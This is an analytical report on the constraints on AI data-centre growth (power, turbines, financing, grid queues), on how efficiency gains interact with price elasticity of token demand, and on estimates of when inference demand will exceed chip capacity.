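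Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection can build their own power stations, usually fuelled by natural gas. In April the IEA counted plans for over 100 GW of onsite gas capacity worldwide, nearly all of it in the United States. By August the agency had found about 180 GW of gas plants planned for American data centres, plus 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW elsewhere, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

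Few of these plants exist. When the IEA checked the American onsite projects by satellite in the spring, about one-fifth had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects onsite gas to supply data centres with only 15 to 27 GW by 2030.

A shortage of turbines limits onsite generation. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA reports that deliveries could take around five years, so a developer who orders now may wait as long for a turbine as for a grid connection. Onsite plants also need spare capacity, because an isolated site can't draw on the grid when a generator fails and the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30 to 70% more onsite generation than demand requires. If its forecast of 15 to 27 GW refers to generating capacity, that would support only about 9 to 21 GW of data centre load.

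Cost is a weaker obstacle to onsite generation. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its servers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power station. Even if onsite generation cost as much as nuclear power, it would add only 10 to 20% to the capital cost. Owners would probably pay that to start earlier, so the main constraint is the time needed to get equipment and permits.

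Some data centres could also connect sooner by accepting a non-firm connection, under which they agree to draw less power from the grid when supplies are tight. Batteries would make this easier, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

### Paying for the expansion

Each gigawatt of capacity costs $40 billion to $50 billion. At that price, finishing the 93 sites in the IEA's satellite survey would cost roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion. The IEA estimates that investment in all data centres will total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. Investment in 2025 was $565 billion, according to Asianet Newsable.

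Early in 2026, the largest cloud companies, including specialists such as CoreWeave, planned to raise capital spending by 75% that year to $715 billion, more than the United States invested in its entire energy sector in 2024. If $715 billion of the IEA's $3.9 trillion total is spent in 2026, spending would average about $800 billion a year over the next four years, so it would nearly level off after 2026. This comparison is rough, because these companies also spend on things other than data centres, and other companies build data centres too.

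In earlier years, the large cloud companies could pay for most of their investment with cash from their businesses. The IEA expects their 2026 investment plans to use almost all of the cash they generate. AI companies had already issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Epoch AI estimates total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026 and finds that it consumes most of the largest builders' operating profits.

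A company that invests its own cash can keep building when its share price falls, but one that borrows has to persuade lenders at each new stage that the data centre will earn back its cost. Lenders can change their minds much faster than a campus can be completed. Higher interest rates or doubts about AI revenue would make borrowing more expensive, and the company might postpone its next data halls even if the power was ready.

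The following table illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the large companies' cash from operations is about $730 billion in 2026, just enough to cover their spending, and rises 15% to $840 billion in 2027. Suppose they also want to raise capital spending by another 70%, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same budget buys about 1.3 times as many H100e as it did a year earlier.

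| New borrowing in 2027 | Capital spending | Growth in spending | Growth in H100e added | Installed stock, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $375 billion | $1,215 billion | 1.70x | 2.2x | 126 million H100e |
| $200 billion | $1,040 billion | 1.45x | 1.9x | 115 million H100e |
| None | $840 billion | 1.17x | 1.5x | 103 million H100e |

The last column starts from a stock of 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, 33 million of them added that year, and assumes that world additions follow these companies' spending. Without any new borrowing, the stock at the end of 2027 would be 18% smaller. The effect would be much larger in later years, because each year's additions start from a lower level. The table probably understates how much the companies need to borrow, since they also pay dividends and buy back shares.

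Investors have already become more cautious. The market value of specialist AI cloud companies (neo-clouds) rose by 110%, or about $0.5 trillion, between March and October 2025, but they had lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. An investment fund that holds such companies had fallen more than 43% in 2026 by the time the *World Energy Outlook* appeared, according to Asianet Newsable. The large cloud companies' value stagnated. Construction continued throughout, so falling share prices alone have not yet slowed the total expansion, but neo-clouds would probably cut back first if lenders withdrew.

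### How analysts discount announced projects

A developer can request power at several sites and build at only one, or request it early to hold a place in the queue. Project lists therefore overstate how much will be built, and analysts have to decide how much to subtract.

ERCOT's preparations for Batch Zero are a worked example. In September it sorted its requests into three groups, according to the National Law Review:

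| ERCOT's category | Projects | GW | Share of GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load, the top tier | 204 | 66.4 | 13% |
| Studied load, the second tier | 158 | 127.9 | 26% |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 | 61% |

The first step removed three-fifths of the power requested. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

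Even the top tier looks too large as a forecast for 2030. The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of data centres of all kinds by then, and the United States accounts for about half of announced additions. If it also built half of the total, it would add about 60 GW, less than the 66 GW of top-tier projects in Texas alone. Either many of these projects will open late or never, or the IEA's forecast is too low.

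Deposits are one test of whether large users are committed to their projects. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most of them had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter Batch Zero. That is $50 million for a gigawatt site, or roughly a thousandth of the site's cost, including chips. Such a deposit deters idle requests, but a well-funded developer could easily make several. Texas regulators have since proposed a standard contract that would charge users the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum bill based on their contracted peak demand. This would make it expensive to request more power than a site needs.

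The IEA found that a fifth of American onsite gas projects had reached land clearing or construction. Applying that share to the 100 GW or more planned gives about 20 GW, near the middle of the agency's range for 2030. Projects can still stop after construction begins, and local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

Analysts can also forecast capacity from equipment shipments instead of a list of announced projects. The IEA's electricity model starts from projected server shipments, with AI servers rising to about 20 GW a year by 2030, not counting power for cooling. This method accounts for the fact that data centers can't run more chips than factories deliver, however many sites are announced. For distant years, it also avoids undercounting, since a list of today's projects leaves out those not yet announced.

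### What this does to a rapid expansion

The rapid expansion considered earlier would raise annual AI chip production in 2030 by 50 GW, measured as IT load. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, filling data centres with those chips would require an extra $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion a year, about three times the average annual investment the agency expects from 2026 to 2030. Companies could not cover this with cash from their existing businesses, so they would need either a very large rise in AI revenue or lenders who were confident of one. Similarly, Epoch AI argues that once the leading AI developers use most of the world's compute, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double each year, which it thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

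Supplying the power would be nearly as difficult. Data centres with 50 GW of IT load would draw 60 to 65 GW in total, including cooling and electrical losses. If onsite gas supplied all of it, developers would need to install 78 to 110 GW of generators every year, several times what the IEA expects them to have installed in total by 2030. Most sites would need the grid, and a connection that takes five years must already be under way to serve a site opening in 2030.

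A shortage of powered sites would first appear as a longer deployment lag, because

*capacity switched on = the smaller of (chips delivered, chips that powered sites can hold)*

Chips waiting for power would count in the installed stock but do no work. Buyers would not accept this for long, because a six-month wait uses up 8 to 17% of a chip's three-to-six-year life. They would order fewer chips, so the power shortage would also reduce shipments.

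The limits would therefore probably take effect in stages. According to the IEA, the memory shortage allows at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until the end of 2027. During that time, power mainly determines which of them start late and where. If memory makers and ASML then expand as planned, finance and grid connections could limit growth before lithography does. The IEA says its high-growth scenario now looks closer to its central one in the near term, but it sees more room for faster growth after 2030, when there will have been time to build new factories, turbines and power lines.

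Limits on money and power also affect H100e capacity differently. A fixed budget still buys about 30% more H100e each year because chips get cheaper relative to their speed. With a fixed power supply, owners can raise capacity by replacing old chips early. A gigawatt of B200s has about 1.5 times the peak speed of a gigawatt of H100s, so replacing H100s with B200s can raise a site's H100e capacity by about half without more power.

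## How efficiency gains change the compute that is needed

Better chips give a site more H100e, and better software gets more tokens out of each one. Software has improved much faster. The IEA finds that the leading AI chips have gained 30 to 40% a year in performance per watt over the past decade, while the energy that a given AI task needs has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI use stayed fixed, gains of that size would make most planned data centres unnecessary within a few years. A forecast of compute therefore depends heavily on how much more AI people use as it gets cheaper.

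### Training, running and energy per task

Gains in software efficiency reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given score. The IEA cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that this compute has halved about every eight months, which makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. A developer could therefore match last year's model with about a third of the compute. But most developers want a better model, so they use the saved compute for a more ambitious training run.

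Many smaller software changes make models more efficient to run. With batching, a chip handles many users' requests together, so it fetches the model from memory once for all of them. Caching reuses work already done on repeated text, such as a long instruction at the start of every request. Quantisation stores the model in shorter, less precise numbers, so there is less data to move. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

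The IEA gives no single annual rate for these methods, but Google's figures provide a rough estimate. Google reported that the energy used by a median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. If better chips contributed about 1.35x, the remaining 24x came from better models, better software and fuller use of the machines. This estimate covers one company's product in what may have been an unusually good year.

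Energy per task combines the effects of chips, software and buildings. An older data centre might use 1.6 times the energy of its computing equipment, while the best large ones use 1.1 to 1.2 times. Moving from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total energy use by a quarter, but an operator can do this only once. According to the IEA, Google puts its median prompt at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), OpenAI puts its average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, and Microsoft Research estimates a median of 0.34 Wh for very large models. Medians are a poor guide to heavy use, since Google's would stay at 0.24 Wh even if the most demanding tenth of prompts used a hundred times as much energy.

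### Why the estimates differ

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. It found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. The median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on a composite index of benchmarks in January and 0.44 by the end of the year.

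| What stays fixed | What the estimate tracks | Improvement per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | Compute to train a model | 2.8x | Ho and colleagues, cited by the IEA |
| An arithmetic operation | Energy used by leading chips | 1.3x to 1.4x | IEA |
| A type of task | Energy | At least 10x | IEA |
| Google's median text prompt | Energy | 33x, to May 2025 | IEA |
| GPT-4's level of capability | Lowest price on the market | About 32x, over two years | Demirer and colleagues |
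| Nothing: whatever customers bought | Average price per token | About 1x, in 2025 | Demirer and colleagues |

Estimates that hold a benchmark score constant probably overstate the gain to customers, because a small new model can match an old one on a test without being as useful. Open models, which anyone can run, cost nearly 90% less than closed models with the same score. But they accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, so customers evidently saw differences that the score didn't measure.

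For a compute forecast, the 33x figure applies to work that people were already doing and are happy to keep doing the same way. The 1x figure is closer to what they actually bought. A realistic gain lies between the two and varies by customer.

### From efficiency to compute

Suppose that each token needs an amount of compute *c* and that its price *p* is proportional to *c*. Customers buy *Q* tokens, with a constant price elasticity ε:

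*Q = A × p^(−ε)*

Here *A* stands for everything other than price that affects demand. If efficiency rises by a factor E, each token needs *c*/E, the price falls to *p*/E, and customers buy E^ε times as many tokens. Total compute is the number of tokens times the compute per token, so it changes by a factor of

*E^ε ÷ E = E^(ε−1)*

For a threefold gain in efficiency, this gives:

| Elasticity ε | Tokens used | Compute needed | Share of the saving lost to rebound |
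|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73x | 0.58x | 37% |
| 1 | 3x | 1x | 100% |
| 1.5 | 5.2x | 1.73x | 210% |

With no rebound, compute would fall to 0.33x, and the last column shows how much of that saving the extra use offsets. Economists call a rebound of more than 100% the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Larger efficiency gains widen the range of outcomes, so with E = 10, compute falls to 0.32x at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to 3.2x at 1.5. Customers' spending changes by the same factor as compute, so spending data can also help test the relation.

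The formula assumes that sellers pass the whole gain on to customers. If the price falls only by a factor of E^π, with π less than 1, compute changes by a factor of E^(πε−1). For example, with E = 3 and ε = 1.5, compute rises to 1.73x if sellers pass on the whole gain but falls to 0.76x if they pass on half (π = 0.5). In practice, sellers pass on gains unevenly. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly kept their launch price, while hosts of open models changed prices often. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version, by about 80% in July 2026 and the mid-range Terra by 20%, but left the most powerful version, Sol, unchanged.

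The formula also assumes that quality stays the same and that nothing else increases demand. A customer who spends the saving on a larger model uses more compute per token than it allows for. If other growth, such as new users or new abilities, multiplies demand at constant prices by G, compute changes by a factor of G × E^(ε−1).

Unlike better software, cheaper chips lower the price of a token without changing the H100e it needs. If chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective, as they have in a typical year, demand for H100e rises by a factor of 1.3^ε. Even at an elasticity (ε) of 0.5, demand rises 14%, while spending falls 12%. The same improvement can therefore raise a forecast made in H100e and lower one made in dollars.

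### How use responds to price

Demirer and colleagues provide the most careful estimates of price elasticity so far. Because many companies host the same open model at different prices, they could compare how much an identical product was used at each price. In their preferred regression, which controls for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.11% more tokens. A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of only 0.55, but this is biased downward because better models both cost more and attract more use.

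The 1.11 estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95% range is about 0.7 to 1.5. If efficiency triples, the compute needed would fall to 0.7x its original level at the bottom of that range and rise to 1.8x at the top.

These figures also overstate how the whole market responds. A customer who moves to a cheaper host adds tokens there without adding any to the world total, and OpenRouter's software steers many requests towards cheap hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore think a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, since firms may take time to decide how much to use AI, and a year of falling prices could affect use far more than a week's discount.

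*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also finds that overall demand responds weakly to price, but that total use of some very cheap, fast models rose sharply as developers processed longer texts and ran more iterations. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found that the new Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took use from its predecessor, whereas the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 seemed to add to total use. Grok was free in one popular coding application, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of small price changes.

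OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports the effects of a larger price cut. Developers on OpenRouter could buy Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August 2026. With OpenAI's own cuts on 30 July, the total discount reached 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Daily use rose 5.6x for Terra and 13.8x for Luna, compared with 1.1x for Sol, which had no discount. The implied price elasticities are about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

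It is hard to tell how much of this was new demand. OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share to losses by rival developers, but models can gain share without taking use from others. Terra and Luna went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens. If use of every other model had stayed level, total use would have grown by 8% and the other models' share would still have fallen by seven points. Token use rose at most other developers, though not at Anthropic. Terra and Luna were also less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use was probably growing already.

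After the half-price offer ended and the price doubled, average daily use over the next six days was 1.38 times its level during the offer. Developers who have built a model into a product do not quickly remove it, which is one reason to expect a higher elasticity over years than over weeks. However, six days is a very short record.

A discount also leads to more compute use than an efficiency gain that lowers the price by the same amount. If OpenAI's cost of running Luna did not change, the compute used to run it rose 13.8x, in line with its use, while customers' spending on it rose about 1.4x. If the same price cut had come from a tenfold efficiency gain, compute would have risen only about 1.4x.

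The evidence puts the short-run elasticity of the whole market below 1, with a much wider range for the long run. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) obtains a higher figure, 1.42, by halving the price of tokens in an economic model, so the figure reflects the model's assumptions rather than observed purchases.

### Spending after DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released open models in early 2025 that performed about as well as some closed frontier models at much lower prices. By the middle of the year, their share of tokens on OpenRouter had peaked at 20%. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies still spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned a steep rise for 2026, which suggests that cheaper models did not reduce the need for chips. Major model providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and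 five times the revenue. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity.

So a large efficiency gain did not reduce total spending, but this does not show that the gain caused the growth. Suppose that compute per task fell sevenfold in 2025, which is roughly the IEA's tenfold fall in energy per task after taking out the contribution of chips, and that compute in use tripled along with the installed stock:

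| Elasticity ε | Change in compute from efficiency alone | Other growth in demand needed to triple compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38x | 7.9x |
| 1 | 1x | 3x |
| 1.5 | 2.6x | 1.1x |

Every row fits the same total, so the elasticity can't be determined from growth in chips or spending alone, and a low elasticity combined with rapid adoption is consistent with the record. The cause of past growth still matters for forecasts. If adoption drove it, compute needs could fall as efficiency keeps improving after most potential users have adopted AI, whereas if cheaper tokens drove it, further efficiency gains would continue to add demand.

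### Models with fixed and responsive demand

Some projections, such as the IEA's High Efficiency case, take demand for AI services as given, so any efficiency gain in them reduces power use. The IEA's main projection is based on server shipments, so software gains lower it only if buyers respond by ordering fewer servers.

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, let demand respond. They add an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates energy markets over decades, and run it for the United States to 2050. Their basic equation is

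*electricity = computing operations × energy per operation*

The number of operations depends on national income and price. In the baseline, energy per operation never falls, and American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of the country's electricity. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres worldwide to use about 465 TWh in 2030, so the baseline is high, as one would expect without efficiency gains.

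Two further scenarios add efficiency gains. In the rapid one, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, or about 1.34x a year. In the slow one, it rises by 180% a decade, or about 1.11x a year. Kim and colleagues call the outcome efficiency-dominant when energy per operation falls faster than the number of operations grows, and demand-dominant when the reverse is true. Under rapid gains, the outcome is demand-dominant only if demand responds extremely strongly to income, or after the gains stop. Under slow gains, a more moderate response is enough. The change from efficiency-dominant to demand-dominant can shift by decades depending on how long the gains last.

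Income elasticity, the percentage rise in use that follows a 1% rise in income, has the strongest influence in the model in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*. A chart in the paper's review version shows that raising it from 2.5 to 3.5 increases mid-century power use by 146%, and lowering it to 1.6 reduces power use by 56%. Varying the price elasticity between 0.2 and 1.2 changes power use by no more than 5% in either direction.

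That 5% does not mean that cheaper AI would have little effect on use, because Kim and colleagues tested price elasticity with efficiency held fixed. The price of computing therefore probably changed very little, and with E = 1 the factor E^(ε−1) equals 1 whatever the elasticity. They also based their price elasticities on studies of internet services and bitcoin rather than AI purchases, and argued that price matters little because electricity and compute are a small share of the value of AI services.

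Income growth is unlikely to have driven the recent boom in AI compute. The paper's rapid scenario assumes efficiency gains close to those AI chips have achieved, but it pushes power use to what the paper calls "implausibly low levels". AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 while chips became about a third more efficient, so the number of operations roughly doubled. If income growth of 3% a year were the only cause, the income elasticity would have to exceed 20, and the highest value in the paper is 10. New abilities, new users and lower prices must explain most of the growth. The model also counts operations rather than finished tasks, so it leaves out software efficiency. Its two regimes help frame a forecast, but its numbers for 2050 deserve little weight.

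### Why a few heavy tasks can outweigh a large gain

The IEA estimates that the electricity GPUs need ranges from 0.05 Wh for a simple text answer to 50 Wh for an agent task with reasoning, a thousandfold difference. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. An agent plans, uses tools and checks its results, and the IEA's example calls the model four to six times in a row. These values come from open models under standard test conditions, so they indicate the order of magnitude, not the consumption of any commercial service. Making a video can also take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

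A small shift towards such tasks can cancel a large gain. Suppose that the total number of tasks stays the same, that efficiency improves by a factor E for all of them, and that a share *s* of simple queries turns into tasks that need R times as much energy. Total energy then stays level when

*s = (E − 1) ÷ (R − 1)*

A tenfold efficiency gain would disappear if 0.9% of queries became tasks that need 1,000 times as much energy, or if 9% became tasks that need 100 times as much. Google's 33-fold gain would disappear if 3.2% of queries became tasks that need 1,000 times as much energy.

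The IEA calculated that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of the electricity that data centres use today. At 50 Wh each, 200 million agent tasks a day would use the same amount. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use 465 TWh in 2030. If all of that went to agents and their efficiency did not improve, it would cover about 25 billion such tasks a day, or three for every person alive. With another tenfold efficiency gain, it would cover 250 billion. Demand on that scale seems implausible if people have to read every answer, but agents can work continuously without anyone waiting for them.

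*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) links agents to the rebound effect. A lower price brings in work that was not worth running before, so use may stay flat through several price cuts and then jump. In that case, elasticities measured on today's customers would miss most of the response. Agents also became useful because models got better at long tasks. The resulting growth in use belongs in G in the formula, which efficiency gains do not directly affect.

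Forecasters cannot yet tell how much of the planned capacity will be needed for agents. Companies have published the energy use of a typical query, but the IEA found that none had said how it would divide its planned capacity among training, agents, video and simple text.

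## Demand for tokens against the capacity to serve them

Agents could in principle absorb any amount of computing, so a forecaster needs to know how close today's use is to what the chips can deliver. Epoch AI compared the two in May 2026 and found that demand was growing about 10x a year and capacity about 3.4x. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla made the comparison for an Epoch AI newsletter series that carries its researchers' own, more opinionated views (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The supply estimate is an engineering calculation that a reader can check line by line. The demand estimate is much rougher and accounts for most of the uncertainty about a compute crunch.

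### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

In this hypothetical calculation, all 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model has a trillion weights (the numbers set during training) but uses only 32 billion of them to process any one token. The chips work in racks of 72. A rack of the earlier version, the GB200, can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and move 576 terabytes a second between its memory and its processors. In the basic case, each customer sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

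The rack processes all the tokens of a prompt together. For each token, every active weight needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 64 billion operations. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the text before it, needs more. One customer's prompt takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic. The rack also fetches the 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, but it does this only once for all customers. With a few hundred customers, the arithmetic takes hundreds of milliseconds while the fetching still takes about one, so processing speed limits this stage.

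Unlike reading the prompt, writing the answer happens one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. The rack fetches the 500 gigabytes again for every token, which takes 868 milliseconds over a 1,000-token answer. At each step it also fetches about 265 megabytes of saved results per customer, so that the model doesn't have to reread the prompt. This adds 0.5 milliseconds per customer over the whole answer. The rack does little arithmetic at each step because it processes only one new token per customer, so memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory, limits this stage.

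Batching spreads those 868 milliseconds over many customers. Operators can also use the idle processors to start reading the next batch's prompts while memory is busy with the current answers. When the two kinds of work overlap fully, a batch of B customers takes

*time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × B (memory), in milliseconds*

| Batch size | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory (ms) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each customer |
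|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 870 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 | 333 |

The rack reaches its maximum throughput at about 870 customers. Beyond that, computing speed limits it, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. Longer prompts lower the number of customers at which this happens, because attention computation grows with the square of prompt length. With 25,000-token prompts, the rack reaches its maximum at about 130 customers.

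Speculative decoding cuts the number of times the rack has to fetch the weights. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that it triples writing speed at a given batch size and raises total output by 1.6 to 2x, but only while memory is the limit. Including this gain, they estimate about 610,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack and 36 billion for all the world's Blackwell racks.

### Calibration on measured runs

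Real racks fall well short of these speeds because chips lose time exchanging data with one another and the scheduling software is imperfect. To correct for this, Emberson and Sevilla used InferenceX, a collection of thousands of speed tests that SemiAnalysis runs on real hardware. They compared their predictions with the measured speeds from 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor with the same basic design. The uncorrected predictions were too fast by a factor of five on average.

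They then fitted three corrections to the runs. Processors reach 65% of their rated speed, memory reaches 30% of its rated bandwidth, and each step carries a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. They could separate these effects because the runs cover many batch sizes, and a fixed delay matters most when the batch is small. The 30% is low partly because it also includes the time chips spend passing data to each other, which the theory leaves out.

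These corrections lower a GB200 rack's output from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The cut is much smaller than fivefold because the theory's error shrinks at high output. The size of the cut is also the least certain part of the estimate, since even the fastest runs used systems much smaller than a full rack. If large racks lose more time to communication than small ones, the true total is lower.

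The table below scales the calibrated model up to all the Blackwell chips. Output is forty times higher for the shortest prompts than for the longest, but this overstates how sensitive capacity is to prompt length, because a rack serving long prompts reads far more text for each answer. Counting the tokens it reads as well as those it writes gives a narrower range:

| Prompt and answer length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
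|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Emberson and Sevilla expect capacity to grow 3.4x a year for a fixed model and prompt length. They base this on the growth of the world's processing speed, at 3.4x a year, and memory bandwidth, at 4.1x a year. Capacity could grow at the faster rate for a while, particularly for the long prompts of software agents, but in the long run the slower rate limits it. In their simulations the difference was small, and 3.4x fitted both short and long prompts well.

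### Three ways to estimate demand

Google processed about 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products in May 2026, according to its published figures. That total very likely includes the tokens that the models read as well as those they write. If prompts are eight times as long as answers, the models were writing about 130 million tokens a second, less than 1% of the 20 billion that the Blackwell chips could write at that prompt length.

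Emberson and Sevilla use an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that worldwide traffic is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. They compare this with the 20 billion and 6 billion output tokens a second that the chips could write in the short and medium cases, and conclude that capacity is sufficient in both. The margin is much wider if the 5 billion includes tokens read, as Google's count does. Worldwide traffic would then take 3 to 8% of the Blackwell capacity in the right-hand column of the table.

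The third estimate applies the heaviest users' consumption to all developers who use AI daily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens of Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million of Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which implies about 14 million daily users. If they all used as much as Meta's staff, they would need 0.2 billion output tokens a second. If they each spent $300 a day on Kimi K2.6, they would need 4 billion.

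The top of that range is hard to believe as a measure of demand today. Fourteen million engineers spending $300 a day would spend about $1.5 trillion a year, or just over $1 trillion if they worked 250 days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The 4 billion figure describes what the world's engineers might want if all their employers copied the most generous one. The lower figure comes from tokens that a large company used, though a technology company is probably not a typical employer either.

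Emberson and Sevilla list further reasons for caution. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the traffic are, or how long the prompts have become. Prices for using models through an API, the interface that software uses to send them requests, have fallen a great deal, which increases use. At launch, GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4. Their growth rate of 10x a year, taken from Google and Exponential View, therefore includes some response to cheaper tokens. They also hold inference efficiency fixed, although better efficiency brings in new uses and makes small models usable for work that had needed large ones.

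Real capacity for agents, however, is probably higher than the 25,000- and 128,000-token figures suggest, because the model treats every request as a single turn and so leaves out the compute saved by caching. Caching saves the most for agents, which send much the same text again and again. The Apple estimate does allow for caching, by pricing 80% of the tokens read at the cheaper rate for reused text.

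### When demand overtakes capacity

If capacity starts at S and grows by a factor *g*ₛ a year, and demand starts at D and grows by *g*ᴅ, then demand catches up after

*years = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ ln(gᴅ ÷ gₛ)*

If capacity starts at 6 billion tokens a second and grows 3.4x a year, demand that starts at 4 billion overtakes it in 0.4 years if demand grows 10x a year and in 1.1 years if it grows 5x. At 3x, demand never catches up, and spare capacity keeps growing. These times count from about spring 2026, because the capacity figure covers chips sold by the end of 2025 and most of those took another three to six months to start running. Demand therefore exceeds capacity in autumn 2026 in the 10x case and in the middle of 2027 in the 5x case.

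Small changes in the growth of capacity move the date a long way when demand grows slowly. Replacing 3.4x with the latest annual rates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 2.6x for 8-bit compute and 4.6x for the capacity to run agents, gives:

| Annual growth in capacity | Demand grows 10x | Demand grows 5x | Demand grows 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6x | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 3.4x | 0.4 years | 1.1 years | Never |
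| 4.6x | 0.5 years | 4.9 years | Never |

The result hardly depends on capacity at 10x, but at 5x it ranges from seven months to nearly five years. The higher capacity rate is more relevant if agents account for most of the new demand.

The starting point matters even more. If demand begins at the 0.2 billion tokens that Meta's use implies, 10x growth would take 3.2 years to fill 6 billion of capacity, so demand would reach capacity in mid-2029. Starting from Apple's limit and then applying 10x growth is inconsistent, because that growth rate comes from actual traffic and engineers have yet to reach the limit. After a year of 10x growth, the same engineers would have to spend $15 trillion a year at constant prices.

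Umans' *The token gap*, a post on a vendor's blog, forecasts that demand will pass capacity between late 2026 and mid-2027. It takes its supply growth from Epoch AI, so the agreement isn't independent support. It does show how much efficiency would have to improve. If demand grows 7x to 30x a year and chips supply 3.4x, better models and software have to cut the computing needed per task by 2x to 9x a year. Computing per task probably fell about sevenfold in 2025, well more than the lower end requires.

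### Rationing in 2026

AI companies ran short of chips, which would be surprising if the world's traffic needed only a few per cent of the Blackwell chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Developers said that usage limits and blocked third-party tools looked like a compute crunch, a point the interviewer raised with Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Krohn's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks* reports that OpenAI paused sign-ups to its video service Sora to free chips for other work, and that GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its coding assistant Copilot.

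Outages are weaker evidence of a compute shortage, because software faults can cause them as easily as a lack of chips can. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, Alderson points to a month in which Claude's website was available 98.92% of the time, or down for nearly eight hours. Alderson takes this as a sign that Anthropic could not meet demand, but also says the service had always had problems.

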